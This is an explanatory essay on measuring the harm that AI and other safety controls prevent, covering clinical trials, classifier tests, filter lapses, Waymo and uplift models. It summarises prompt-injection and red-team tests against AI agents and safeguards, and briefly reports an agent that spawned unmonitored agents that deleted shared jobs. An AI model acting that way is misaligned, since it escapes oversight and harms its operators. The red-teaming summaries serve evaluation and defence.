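The planners expected a failure rate of 2% and chose a sample large enough to detect a fall to 1%. Halving the failures was a lot to ask of a tool that gives advice. To see what a smaller benefit would require, take the usual formula for the number of people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the harm rate without the control and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.84 corresponds to 80% power and the customary 5% risk of a false alarm. Power is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real.

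| What the control does | Without it | With it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves treatment failures | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Cuts treatment failures by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Stops 60% of losses from the invented chatbot | 0.1% | 0.04% | 30,500 |
| Halves a one-in-a-million harm | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 47 million |

To detect that a safeguard halves a rare harm, an experiment needs about 47 harmed people in the group without the safeguard, however rare the harm is. The rarer the harm, the more people the experiment must include to reach that number. If the harm affects one in a million users, the experiment needs about 94 million users divided between two groups. A very large AI company might have that many, but it would have to learn about nearly every case and deny the safeguard to half of those users during the experiment.

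These figures assume that patients' results are independent, but results for patients of the same officer are not, because they all depend partly on how good that officer is. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar those patients' results are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even that small a similarity raises the required sample from 10,800 to about 16,200 per group, or 32,400 in all. The trial analysed 9,347 patients. If AI Consult really cuts failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

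Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people. NPR applied the number to treatment failures, but it more likely refers to deaths and hospital admissions, for which the trial paper says more than 100,000 patients would be needed.

Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics and probably with many of the same officers. Unless the researchers kept officers in their old groups, around half of the control officers would already have spent weeks learning from AI Consult. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could swap advice. They had no extra incentive to use the tool, and Penda's standards were already high, which left less to improve.

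But a trial too small to detect a benefit does not show that the benefit exists. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and a dozen failures among them could noticeably change the result. Better notes might also do little for patients who would have recovered anyway, as is common in primary care. Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

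The trial rules out the halving of failures that it was designed to find. After adjustment, AI Consult prevented an estimated five or so failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one extra. A small benefit seems somewhat more likely than none, because the adjusted estimate points that way and the alerts were well judged.

The two studies together allow a rough estimate of h, the chance that an error does harm if nobody stops it. The 2025 study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Comparing that with the five fewer failures gives one harm for every 14 errors averted, or about 7%. The range runs from zero to about 18%, and the studies measured errors and failures in different ways. Even so, treating the projected 29,000 averted errors as 29,000 averted harms would overstate the harm prevented by a factor of at least five.

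### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress those extra beats save lives. According to the trial's 1989 preliminary report, the researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and then randomised the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The proxy, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore improved in every patient who entered the main comparison.

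After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, even though the drugs seemed to work when judged by heart monitors alone. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

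CAST needed only about 1,500 patients to show this because deaths were fairly common and the drugs more than doubled them. Nothing in the Penda trials suggests harm of that kind. CAST is relevant here only because a safety measure can improve the thing it targets and still fail patients in a way that nobody is measuring. With AI Consult, the problem might be longer visits. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, against 13.0 without it, which left less time for other patients. The 2026 trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so this may have been a temporary problem.

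People can also generalize too far from a good trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result to patients with heart conditions that the trial didn't study. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one moment, since it concerns the May 2025 release of GPT-4o in a single private network of city clinics. A better model might write better alerts, but officers would not necessarily follow more of them.

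### Dangerous commands planted in front of testers

Some experiments measure whether a control stops a dangerous event, but not how much harm the event would have done. Anthropic ran one to compare auto mode's classifier with the human approval it replaces. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the text had changed.

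The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

These four numbers measure the overlap between the two controls, which is what makes r so hard to estimate. The classifier would have stopped 800 of the 910 commands that got past the testers, but the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 that got past the classifier. A company that already runs the classifier would gain almost nothing from this kind of human check, at least against commands like these.

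It is hard to say how far the 13.6% applies to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a programmer working on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, even though they didn't know what the evaluation was about. Real users approve 97% of prompts, but most of those prompts are harmless, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

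The study is better evidence of the gap between the classifier and the testers than of either rate alone, and the gap is too large for tester boredom alone to explain. But Anthropic reports results only for the dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so a false-block rate, measured on similar commands, is also needed. The planted commands were also blatant, and the classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real overreach in March.

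Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the drop, but unless the vendor chose at random when each command appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also commissioned a test that compared agents with the control on and off. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 attacks ten times each against several AI agents. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded without a reviewer, and 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded with OpenAI's Auto-review. Against three Claude models, about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded without auto mode, and none succeeded with it.

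OpenAI's control prevented more harm, stopping 95 attacks against about two for the classifier on the Claude models. Yet the Claude models were safer in both conditions, because they resisted nearly every attack themselves and left few for the classifier to stop. Harm prevented is the right measure for deciding whether a control is worth having on a particular system, but it is a bad way to compare the safety of two systems. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may already be out of date.

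### Warnings about hallucinations

The simplest control on a chatbot is a warning that it can make mistakes. Researchers can easily test it by showing the warning to a random half of participants. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports such an experiment with 419 people recruited online, who rated the accuracy of answers that were true, slightly false or badly false. Those who saw a warning rated the false answers slightly lower, and their ratings of true answers did not change significantly.

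That is the pattern a company would want. But the participants were there to rate answers, which already makes people more cautious, and none of them had to act on an answer. The warning had less effect in a 2026 trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, in which medical students used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Half saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice, and it made no significant difference to how much students followed its advice.

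Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this trial among 18 studies and judged general warnings to have the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish three things that studies often conflate: whether a person doubts an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Warnings mostly aim to raise doubt, but someone who doubts an answer may still use it if they have no easy way to check it.

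A warning can also make people distrust good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people a language model's help with logic questions and numerical estimates. They tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting words that the model was unsure of, and leaving people to work out the answer that its advice implied. All three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions. But they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly. In the harm formula, correct answers that people reject belong in C, as do correct answers that a checker withholds.

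Helping people check answers seems to work better. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 560 people, in which one group saw web search results beside the model's answers and another ran searches themselves. Both groups rated hallucinated answers as less accurate than people without search results did. Blanchard and colleagues also point to studies where source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, and where describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors. The model's explanations alone did not have this effect, because they made people trust right and wrong answers alike.

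All of these experiments measured what people believed or chose, and none measured whether anyone lost money. A company could test whether the warning reduces losses by showing it to a random half of its customers and comparing refund disputes. A weaker control needs a larger test. If one customer in 1,000 loses money without the warning, and the warning prevents a tenth of those losses, the company would need about 1.5 million customers in each group to detect the difference.

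## Comparisons from live use without random assignment

Companies rarely assign safety controls at random. They switch a control on for everyone or let customers choose, and later look for people who went without it as a comparison group. This costs much less than an experiment and covers real users with something to lose. However, whatever determined who had the control may also affect how much harm people suffer.

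An operator can compare people who use a control with people who don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. If customers could choose whether to use the invented chatbot's checker, for example, careful customers would be more likely to use it than careless ones. Following the same people before and after the control arrives avoids that problem, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a better model. The operator can also study a period when the control broke down, which is the nearest thing to switching it off on purpose. But a breakdown may affect one unusual group of users, and the fault that stops the control can also stop its record-keeping.

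### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

In May and June 2026, Claude Code users could approve the agent's actions themselves or choose auto mode, in which a classifier decides. Anthropic compared the two groups using sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a user who ordered the agent to delete a database would not be counted as harmed by the deletion.

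Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly asked for. Under auto mode the figure was 2.4%, and auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it graded. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if there were 1,000 sessions in each group, but with 100 in each, the difference would be about six sessions against two, which could easily happen by chance.

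Self-selection could produce such a gap even if the classifier had no effect. Anthropic's figures on users' settings show that the people outside auto mode were a mixed group. In June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as one allowing every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If Anthropic counted sessions with such loose rules as manual approval, some of the 6.3% came from commands that no human saw. That comparison is fair for choosing a default, since it reflects how people really work, but it would exaggerate the benefit of auto mode for a programmer who reads every prompt.

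Self-selection could also hide part of a benefit. People tend to choose auto mode for long unattended jobs, and a session with 500 actions has more chances to go wrong than one with 20. Comparing harm per action would adjust for session length, but not for differences in how careful people were or how much they had at stake.

Using a model as the grader is less of a problem if it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If it flags a share s of the sessions with serious harm and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so these errors make the gap look smaller than it is.

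The comparison is misleading if the grader misses a larger share of the harm in one mode than in the other. A grader that resembles auto mode's classifier may miss the same harmful actions that the classifier allowed. If the grader missed half of the serious harm in auto mode and a tenth of it in manual sessions, the true rates would be 4.8% and 7.0%, and auto mode's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.5. Engineers could check for unequal errors by grading a sample from each group without knowing which mode was running.

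The most serious problem is that Anthropic counted only flagged sessions and did not publish how often its pipeline flags manual and auto mode sessions. The table shows what happens if those rates are 1% for manual and 3% for auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 1% | 3% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| All sessions flagged and containing such harm | 0.063% | 0.072% |

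At these rates the ranking reverses, with 630 harmful sessions per million under manual approval and 720 under auto mode. It reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions. That could happen because auto mode sessions are longer, or because the pipeline treats a denial by the classifier as a reason to flag. Denials would then add harmless sessions to the flagged group and lower the percentage of flagged sessions that are harmful. A classifier that prevented no harm, but caused 162 extra flags on harmless sessions for every 100 sessions already flagged, would lower that percentage from 6.3% to 2.4%.

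The unknown flag rates could also favour auto mode. If the pipeline flags 0.5% of auto mode sessions and 1% of manual ones, auto mode is about five times safer per session. The pipeline may also miss some harm entirely. If one unflagged session in 2,000 contained serious harm, both groups' harm rates would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, nearly as much as all the harm in the flagged sessions adds. Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the two flag rates and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions. If one in 2,000 were harmful, a sample of 20,000 would contain about ten harmful sessions.

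Auto mode is probably safer than manual approval as most people practise it, but the experiment with planted commands is better evidence for this than the comparison from live use. In that experiment, the testers approved most of the commands they saw.

### Before and after a change of default

Anthropic has since created a better opportunity for comparison. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. Enterprise accounts and API customers still had to opt in. The users whose default changed did not choose the date, and many people never change a default.

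Comparing July with September would mix the effect of auto mode with the effects of everything else that changed over the summer. To separate them, researchers subtract the change in a group that did not get the control, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose serious harm on the plans with the new default falls from 20 sessions in 10,000 to 12, while on the accounts that kept the old default it falls from 15 to 13. The second group's drop of two presumably came from better models or other shared causes, so the estimated effect of the new default is eight minus two, or six fewer harmful sessions per 10,000.

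The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. That assumption might fail for enterprise accounts, for instance if their administrators tightened other rules in August. The analyst also has to count everyone whose default changed, including people who switched back, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection.

*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) applies the method to Reddit's "Great Ban" of 2020, when the site closed a large number of communities at once. It found a mild overall drop in toxic comments, but a subset of users became significantly more toxic, and a considerable share of previously active users left the site. An average over the remaining users doesn't include what the others wrote elsewhere, so some of the drop may reflect toxic comments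 moving to other sites. A strict AI filter could likewise appear to reduce harm while pushing some of it elsewhere.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an accident that amounted to an unplanned comparison. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms that collect human feedback for training. Roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated around 133 million exchanges there, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught.

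Anthropic therefore had to go back to the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 searched what people had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve medicine or weapons.

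When a study finds no cases of misuse among 50,000 people, the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is still about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. If each person has a probability p of misusing the model, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

People are the right unit for calculating the limit. Using the 133 million exchanges instead would give a limit of 1 in 44 million, but the exchanges are not independent. The average person contributed about 2,700 of them, and someone who wants a weapon will ask about it many times while everyone else will never ask.

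The limit of 1 in 17,000 also assumes that the search found every case. If it found only half, the limit doubles to about 1 in 8,300. The limit also depends on judgement, since counting five dual-use conversations from five different people as misuse would raise it to about 1 in 4,800. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the review covered retained transcripts, so it could not have found misuse in conversations that no longer existed.

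The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the check. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would have looked like those of the other red-teamers. Only 30 of the 378 transcripts were read, and although all 30 were clean, that is consistent with as many as about 35 bad ones in the whole set. There is no sign that any existed, but a few people could have read the other 348 in a few days.

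None of this shows that the filters are useless, because the filters exist to stop a much rarer kind of person. Suppose one user in a million would try to use Claude to make a biological weapon. A group of 50,000 users would have a 95% chance of containing no such person, so Anthropic would almost certainly have found nothing whether or not the filters matter. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, and a single success could do enormous damage.

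The contractors were not a random sample of users either. They were at work, vendors had checked them to some degree, and nobody had announced that the filters were off, so an outsider with bad intentions had no reason to apply. Anthropic (2026) does describe misuse of Claude elsewhere, in cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports one example from that report, in which the biological classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more transmissible or more deadly, on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic acknowledged that similar research could help to develop vaccines, so even this block may not have prevented any harm.

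Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) disagrees with this, because an attacker might be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve. If that is right, short conversations are less reassuring, though the clean search is still some evidence for Anthropic's view.

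The accident shows more directly how N, the exposure term in the harm formula, can be overstated. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters prevented nothing on 133 million exchanges, but an operator that multiplied all of its traffic by the filters' test results would have counted those exchanges as protected. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, did not consider the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist, which thezvi considers the right concern.

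Estimates of a control's value based on its known failures also tend to be too high, because gaps that cause harm get noticed quickly, while harmless ones can last for months or never be found. In another incident that thezvi describes, an employee's agent launched further agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many other jobs on a shared cluster.

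### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, has a more developed way of estimating what would otherwise have happened. It counts its own crashes, works out how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and subtracts:

crashes prevented = miles × human crash rate per mile − crashes that happened

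A driverless taxi is a product rather than a safety control, but the arithmetic would be the same for a control on an AI agent.

Waymo reports that over 220.6 million miles in five cities through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. EVwire puts the reductions at 45 serious crashes, 306 airbag crashes and 707 crashes with any injury. Waymo's own page gives 47 for serious crashes. Both figures are consistent with about three serious crashes, compared with 48 to 50 expected at the human benchmark rate.

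An outsider can check this. Fifty expected crashes in 220.6 million miles is one per 4.4 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so avoiding 94% of the expected crashes means about one fewer every eight days. The company claimed the same rate in June, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Nobody can do the same check on Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4%, because there is no count of use comparable to Waymo's mileage.

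With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. The data for a single city can be too sparse to support any conclusion. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes, compared with 1.2 expected at the benchmark rate, but a driver exactly as safe as the benchmark would have had none about 30% of the time. For this reason, an earlier version of the company's Waymo page charted only the cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison.

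Most of the argument is about the human benchmark. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, but a driverless car records every bump, so a raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Waymo (2023) proposed counting only events that people would normally report, and it had two of these in its first million driverless miles. It also proposed adjusting for road type, traffic, the number of pedestrians, weather and time of day. Each adjustment is reasonable, but each relies on an estimate made by the company with the most to gain. Counts of crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags need less adjustment, because such crashes rarely go unreported.

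Hawkins reported in The Verge article *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete and question how the company presents its technology. Their complaint is easier to investigate than a similar one about an AI filter would be, because the Waymo page follows NHTSA's reporting schedule for such crashes, and Waymo (2025) publishes notes on every change of method and files that let researchers reproduce the results.

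An error in the benchmark affects the percentage reduction much less than the number of crashes prevented. If humans really have half as many serious crashes as Waymo assumes, the expected number falls from 50 to 25. Three crashes would still be 88% fewer, but the number prevented would fall from 47 to 22. The dispute therefore matters much less to a rider choosing a taxi than to someone putting a value on the harm prevented.

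The benchmark also doesn't quite measure harm prevented, because it represents an average driver covering the same miles, with drunk and tired drivers included in the average. Without Waymo, some passengers would have taken a taxi with a professional driver, others would have taken a bus, and others would have stayed at home. Waymo's count of crashes prevented assumes that an average driver would have driven every mile.

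### Posts that come down too late

Social media companies face a problem closer to that of an AI filter. They can count the harmful posts they remove, but they want to know how many people would have seen each post if it had stayed up. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) points out that researchers can't ethically leave illegal posts online for half of the users as an experiment. Researchers use models of how posts spread instead.

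Attention to a post fades, so later removal prevents less engagement. If interest halves every h hours, removing the post after t hours prevents a share 2^(−t/h) of its total engagement. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* simulated removing all posts about a false story from Twitter. Removal within 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, and removal after four hours by 55.6%. A half-life of 4.7 hours fits both results well and implies that removal after 24 hours would prevent only about 3%. These results assume that the platform finds, checks and removes everything in time, and the benefit shrinks sharply if it acts on only some stories.

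In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) measured how much engagement Facebook prevented by removing posts around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They found that 90% of the engagement with a post came within 30 hours. Facebook began removing older content nearly a week after the attack, and those removals prevented less than 1% of the engagement that the researchers predicted the posts would otherwise have had. Facebook could have reported a large number of removals and still have prevented very little exposure.

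Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) studied how much harm a 24-hour deadline for removing harmful content would prevent. Germany, Austria and France passed laws with such a deadline for obviously illegal posts, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act asks platforms only to act "in a timely manner", as the *Audit of takedown delays* notes. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled posting as a self-exciting process, in which every post can trigger further posts and its influence fades over time, so removing a post early also prevents the posts it would have triggered. They concluded that a 24-hour deadline can still reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a fast platform such as Twitter. This is more hopeful than a half-life of 4.7 hours would suggest, largely because it concerns different posts. Unlike an ordinary post, one that keeps triggering others still has much of its audience to reach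 after a day.

The *Audit of takedown delays* is less hopeful. It simulates individual users sharing posts, using removal delays that the researchers estimated from real platforms. It also warns that a platform rushing to meet a deadline may remove the wrong things.

All of these models estimate exposure, so someone still has to judge how much harm a view does. They also base the counterfactual on posts that nobody removed, which may have been less inflammatory than the ones moderators removed. But unlike a block count, they give a platform a curve showing how much exposure each hour of delay adds.

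For a chatbot the curve would be very steep, because the user reads the answer within seconds. A filter prevents almost nothing unless it acts before the answer appears. A ban on an abusive account is more like a late removal. Its value depends on how much more abuse the account would have produced, which an AI company could estimate by tracing weeks of activity on accounts it caught late. The estimate would be too high if banned users opened new accounts.

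### What a comparable benchmark for AI would need

Coding sessions are a worse unit of comparison than the miles used to compare Waymo with human drivers, because a session may last two minutes or two days. Tool calls or hours of work would be better, and AI companies already log both. The companies would also need to count an event that is as hard to miss or dispute as an airbag going off. Anthropic's severity score of 7, for damage at the level of a production database, is a reasonable candidate, provided that people confirm a sample of the model's grades.

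The harder part is finding the human accident rate to compare against. Waymo can use police and other crash records, which exist whether or not driverless cars operate in an area. No agency records how often human programmers delete the wrong table or publish a confidential file, so no one can say how many such accidents an agent with a given control avoids per thousand hours. Companies could measure the human rate in their own engineering teams, since many already write up serious outages. They would also have to record how much harm each accident did, because a log of deleted rows looks the same whether someone restored them from a backup in five minutes or the company lost a week of orders.

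## Models of rare and catastrophic harm

No chatbot is known to have helped someone cause an epidemic, so analysts have no incidents to replay and no count of failures to put into the seat belt formula. An experiment would need tens of millions of users, and even eleven months without Anthropic's biological filters revealed no clear misuse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. That may not be possible when a harm is global or irreversible. Analysts therefore have to build the estimate from its parts, measuring some and guessing others.

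### Five inputs and an invented example

For deliberate misuse, the model multiplies the inputs together:

harm prevented per year = a × (p₁ − p₀) × d × D

Here a is the number of attempts a year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and p₁ is the chance that it succeeds with help from an AI system that has no safeguards. The uplift, p₁ − p₀, is the chance that the AI's help decides the outcome. d is the share of that added danger that the safeguards remove by putting people off or slowing them until they give up, and D is the average damage from a success.

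The table leaves out damage and gives an invented range for the rest.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that unguarded help decides the outcome | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Share that the safeguards deter | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| **Successes prevented a year** | **0.0005** | **9** | **18,000** |

The estimates range from one prevented success every 2,000 years to nine a year. Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about the number of attempts and the uplift. If testing showed the company that its safeguards deter exactly 70%, the range would narrow only from 18,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If the company instead knew that there are 100 attempts a year, the range would narrow to 180-fold. Companies mostly test the safeguards because those are what they can test.

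The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Suppose the safeguards deter 70%, and the other two inputs vary independently, with each tenfold range equally likely (10 to 100 attempts is as likely as 100 to 1,000). The median estimate is then 0.07 successes prevented a year, and 90% of estimates fall between 0.003 and 1.6. The average, or expected value, is 0.32, more than four times the median, because a few combinations with many attempts and high uplift account for most of it.

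A record without catastrophes can cast doubt on some of these estimates. At the high end of the table, there would be ten successful attempts a year without safeguards and an average of one a year with them. Three years without a catastrophe would then have only a 5% chance. With 100 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success for each and 70% deterred, it would take about a century without a catastrophe to cast the same doubt.

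Uncertainty about the damage widens the range further. If a successful attempt could kill anywhere from 1,000 to a million people, the safeguards prevent between half a death and nine million deaths a year.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The company has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than some threshold T to expected large-scale harm. Several of the authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the work as one way to connect scattered test results to decisions about releasing a model.

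The argument starts with a test in which a red team tries to get answers to harmful requests, which experts write to represent the route to harm. The developer records how many hours each tester spends and how many requests succeed, grading each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as an unguarded model's. Constant bans would slow the testers down, so the developer lets them continue and adds time to their totals whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team works out how much time to add for each ban. The result is a curve, E(r), of the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

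The uplift model turns time into risk. A novice who makes Q requests a day on an unguarded assistant reaches a certain chance of success after r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance after r/Q + E(r) days, and some people will have given up by then. The risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work and f(t) describes how the time that people are willing to spend varies. The developer works out R with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. The guarded risk minus the no-assistant risk is what the safety case compares with T. The harm that the safeguards prevent is a different subtraction, the unguarded risk minus the guarded risk.

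In a hypothetical example, a novice without safeguards in the way needs 20 days to reach a given chance of success, and red-team results show that safeguards add 40 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards deter four-fifths of those who would otherwise have reached that chance of success. If a quarter would persist for 60 days, the safeguards deter only half. The red-team results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of how long attackers would persist.

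In the example safety case, that estimate comes from experts, as do many of the other links.

| Link in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| How long it takes to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, with time added for bans |
| The testers are more competent than novice attackers | Hiring for skill, and large payments for success |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert assessment |
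| The assistant can raise risk that far by one route only | Expert assessment of tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of attempts, damage and attackers' patience | Surveyed expert judgement |
| The model's simplifying assumptions are cautious | Expert assessment |
| The developer can react before risk passes T | A simulation, and a commitment to act within a month |

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts a year is fixed, but an assistant that made the task look easy might attract people who would never have tried. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

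The simulation covers the case where someone finds a method that completely defeats the safeguards. With the example inputs, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so responding within a month was enough. This approach doesn't work for harms that an attacker could cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave those to future work.

An assumption that is cautious in a safety case can exaggerate the harm that safeguards prevent. Assuming too many attempts to cause harm overstates the remaining risk, which errs on the safe side when a company is deciding whether to release a model. But it also overstates the risk without safeguards by the same proportion, so the safeguards seem to prevent more harm than they do. A company that wanted to advertise the harm it prevented would need to redo the calculation with low estimates of its inputs.

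The time formula also assumes that attackers stay with the assistant however long its safeguards delay them. If the delay is long enough, the formula gives a lower risk than there would be with no assistant. A real attacker would switch to a search engine or another model before then. So the safeguards on one assistant can reduce risk by at most the difference between the risk with an unguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant. If an equally capable open-weight model is freely available, that difference is close to zero.

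A developer would also need a number for T, the risk it will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds are defined with words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is more helpful than no model. It does seem helpful for comparing safeguards on the same assistant, since the number of attempts and the damage cancel out, but it is much less useful for estimating how many lives a safeguard saves.

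### Anthropic's newer classifiers

Companies publish figures that could go into a model of rare and catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an updated version of the filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past them and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that works across many different requests.

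The 0.05% false-block rate means the filter refuses about 500 harmless queries per million. Those refusals belong in C, the harm that the control causes. A filter that never stopped anything dangerous could have the same rate.

The red-teaming figure is closer to the right input for the uplift model, because it measures the effort of getting past the safeguards. But one discovery in 1,700 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 300 hours to one in 67,000. The red-teamers also have to resemble the attackers for the figure to apply. Many outsiders can search at once and share what they find, so the next attacker may need only a few minutes to copy somebody else's discovery.

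Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of attacks in tests from 86% to 4.4%, so it blocked 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded. That 95% can't serve as d, because it is a share of attempts and d concerns attackers.

### Experiments on uplift

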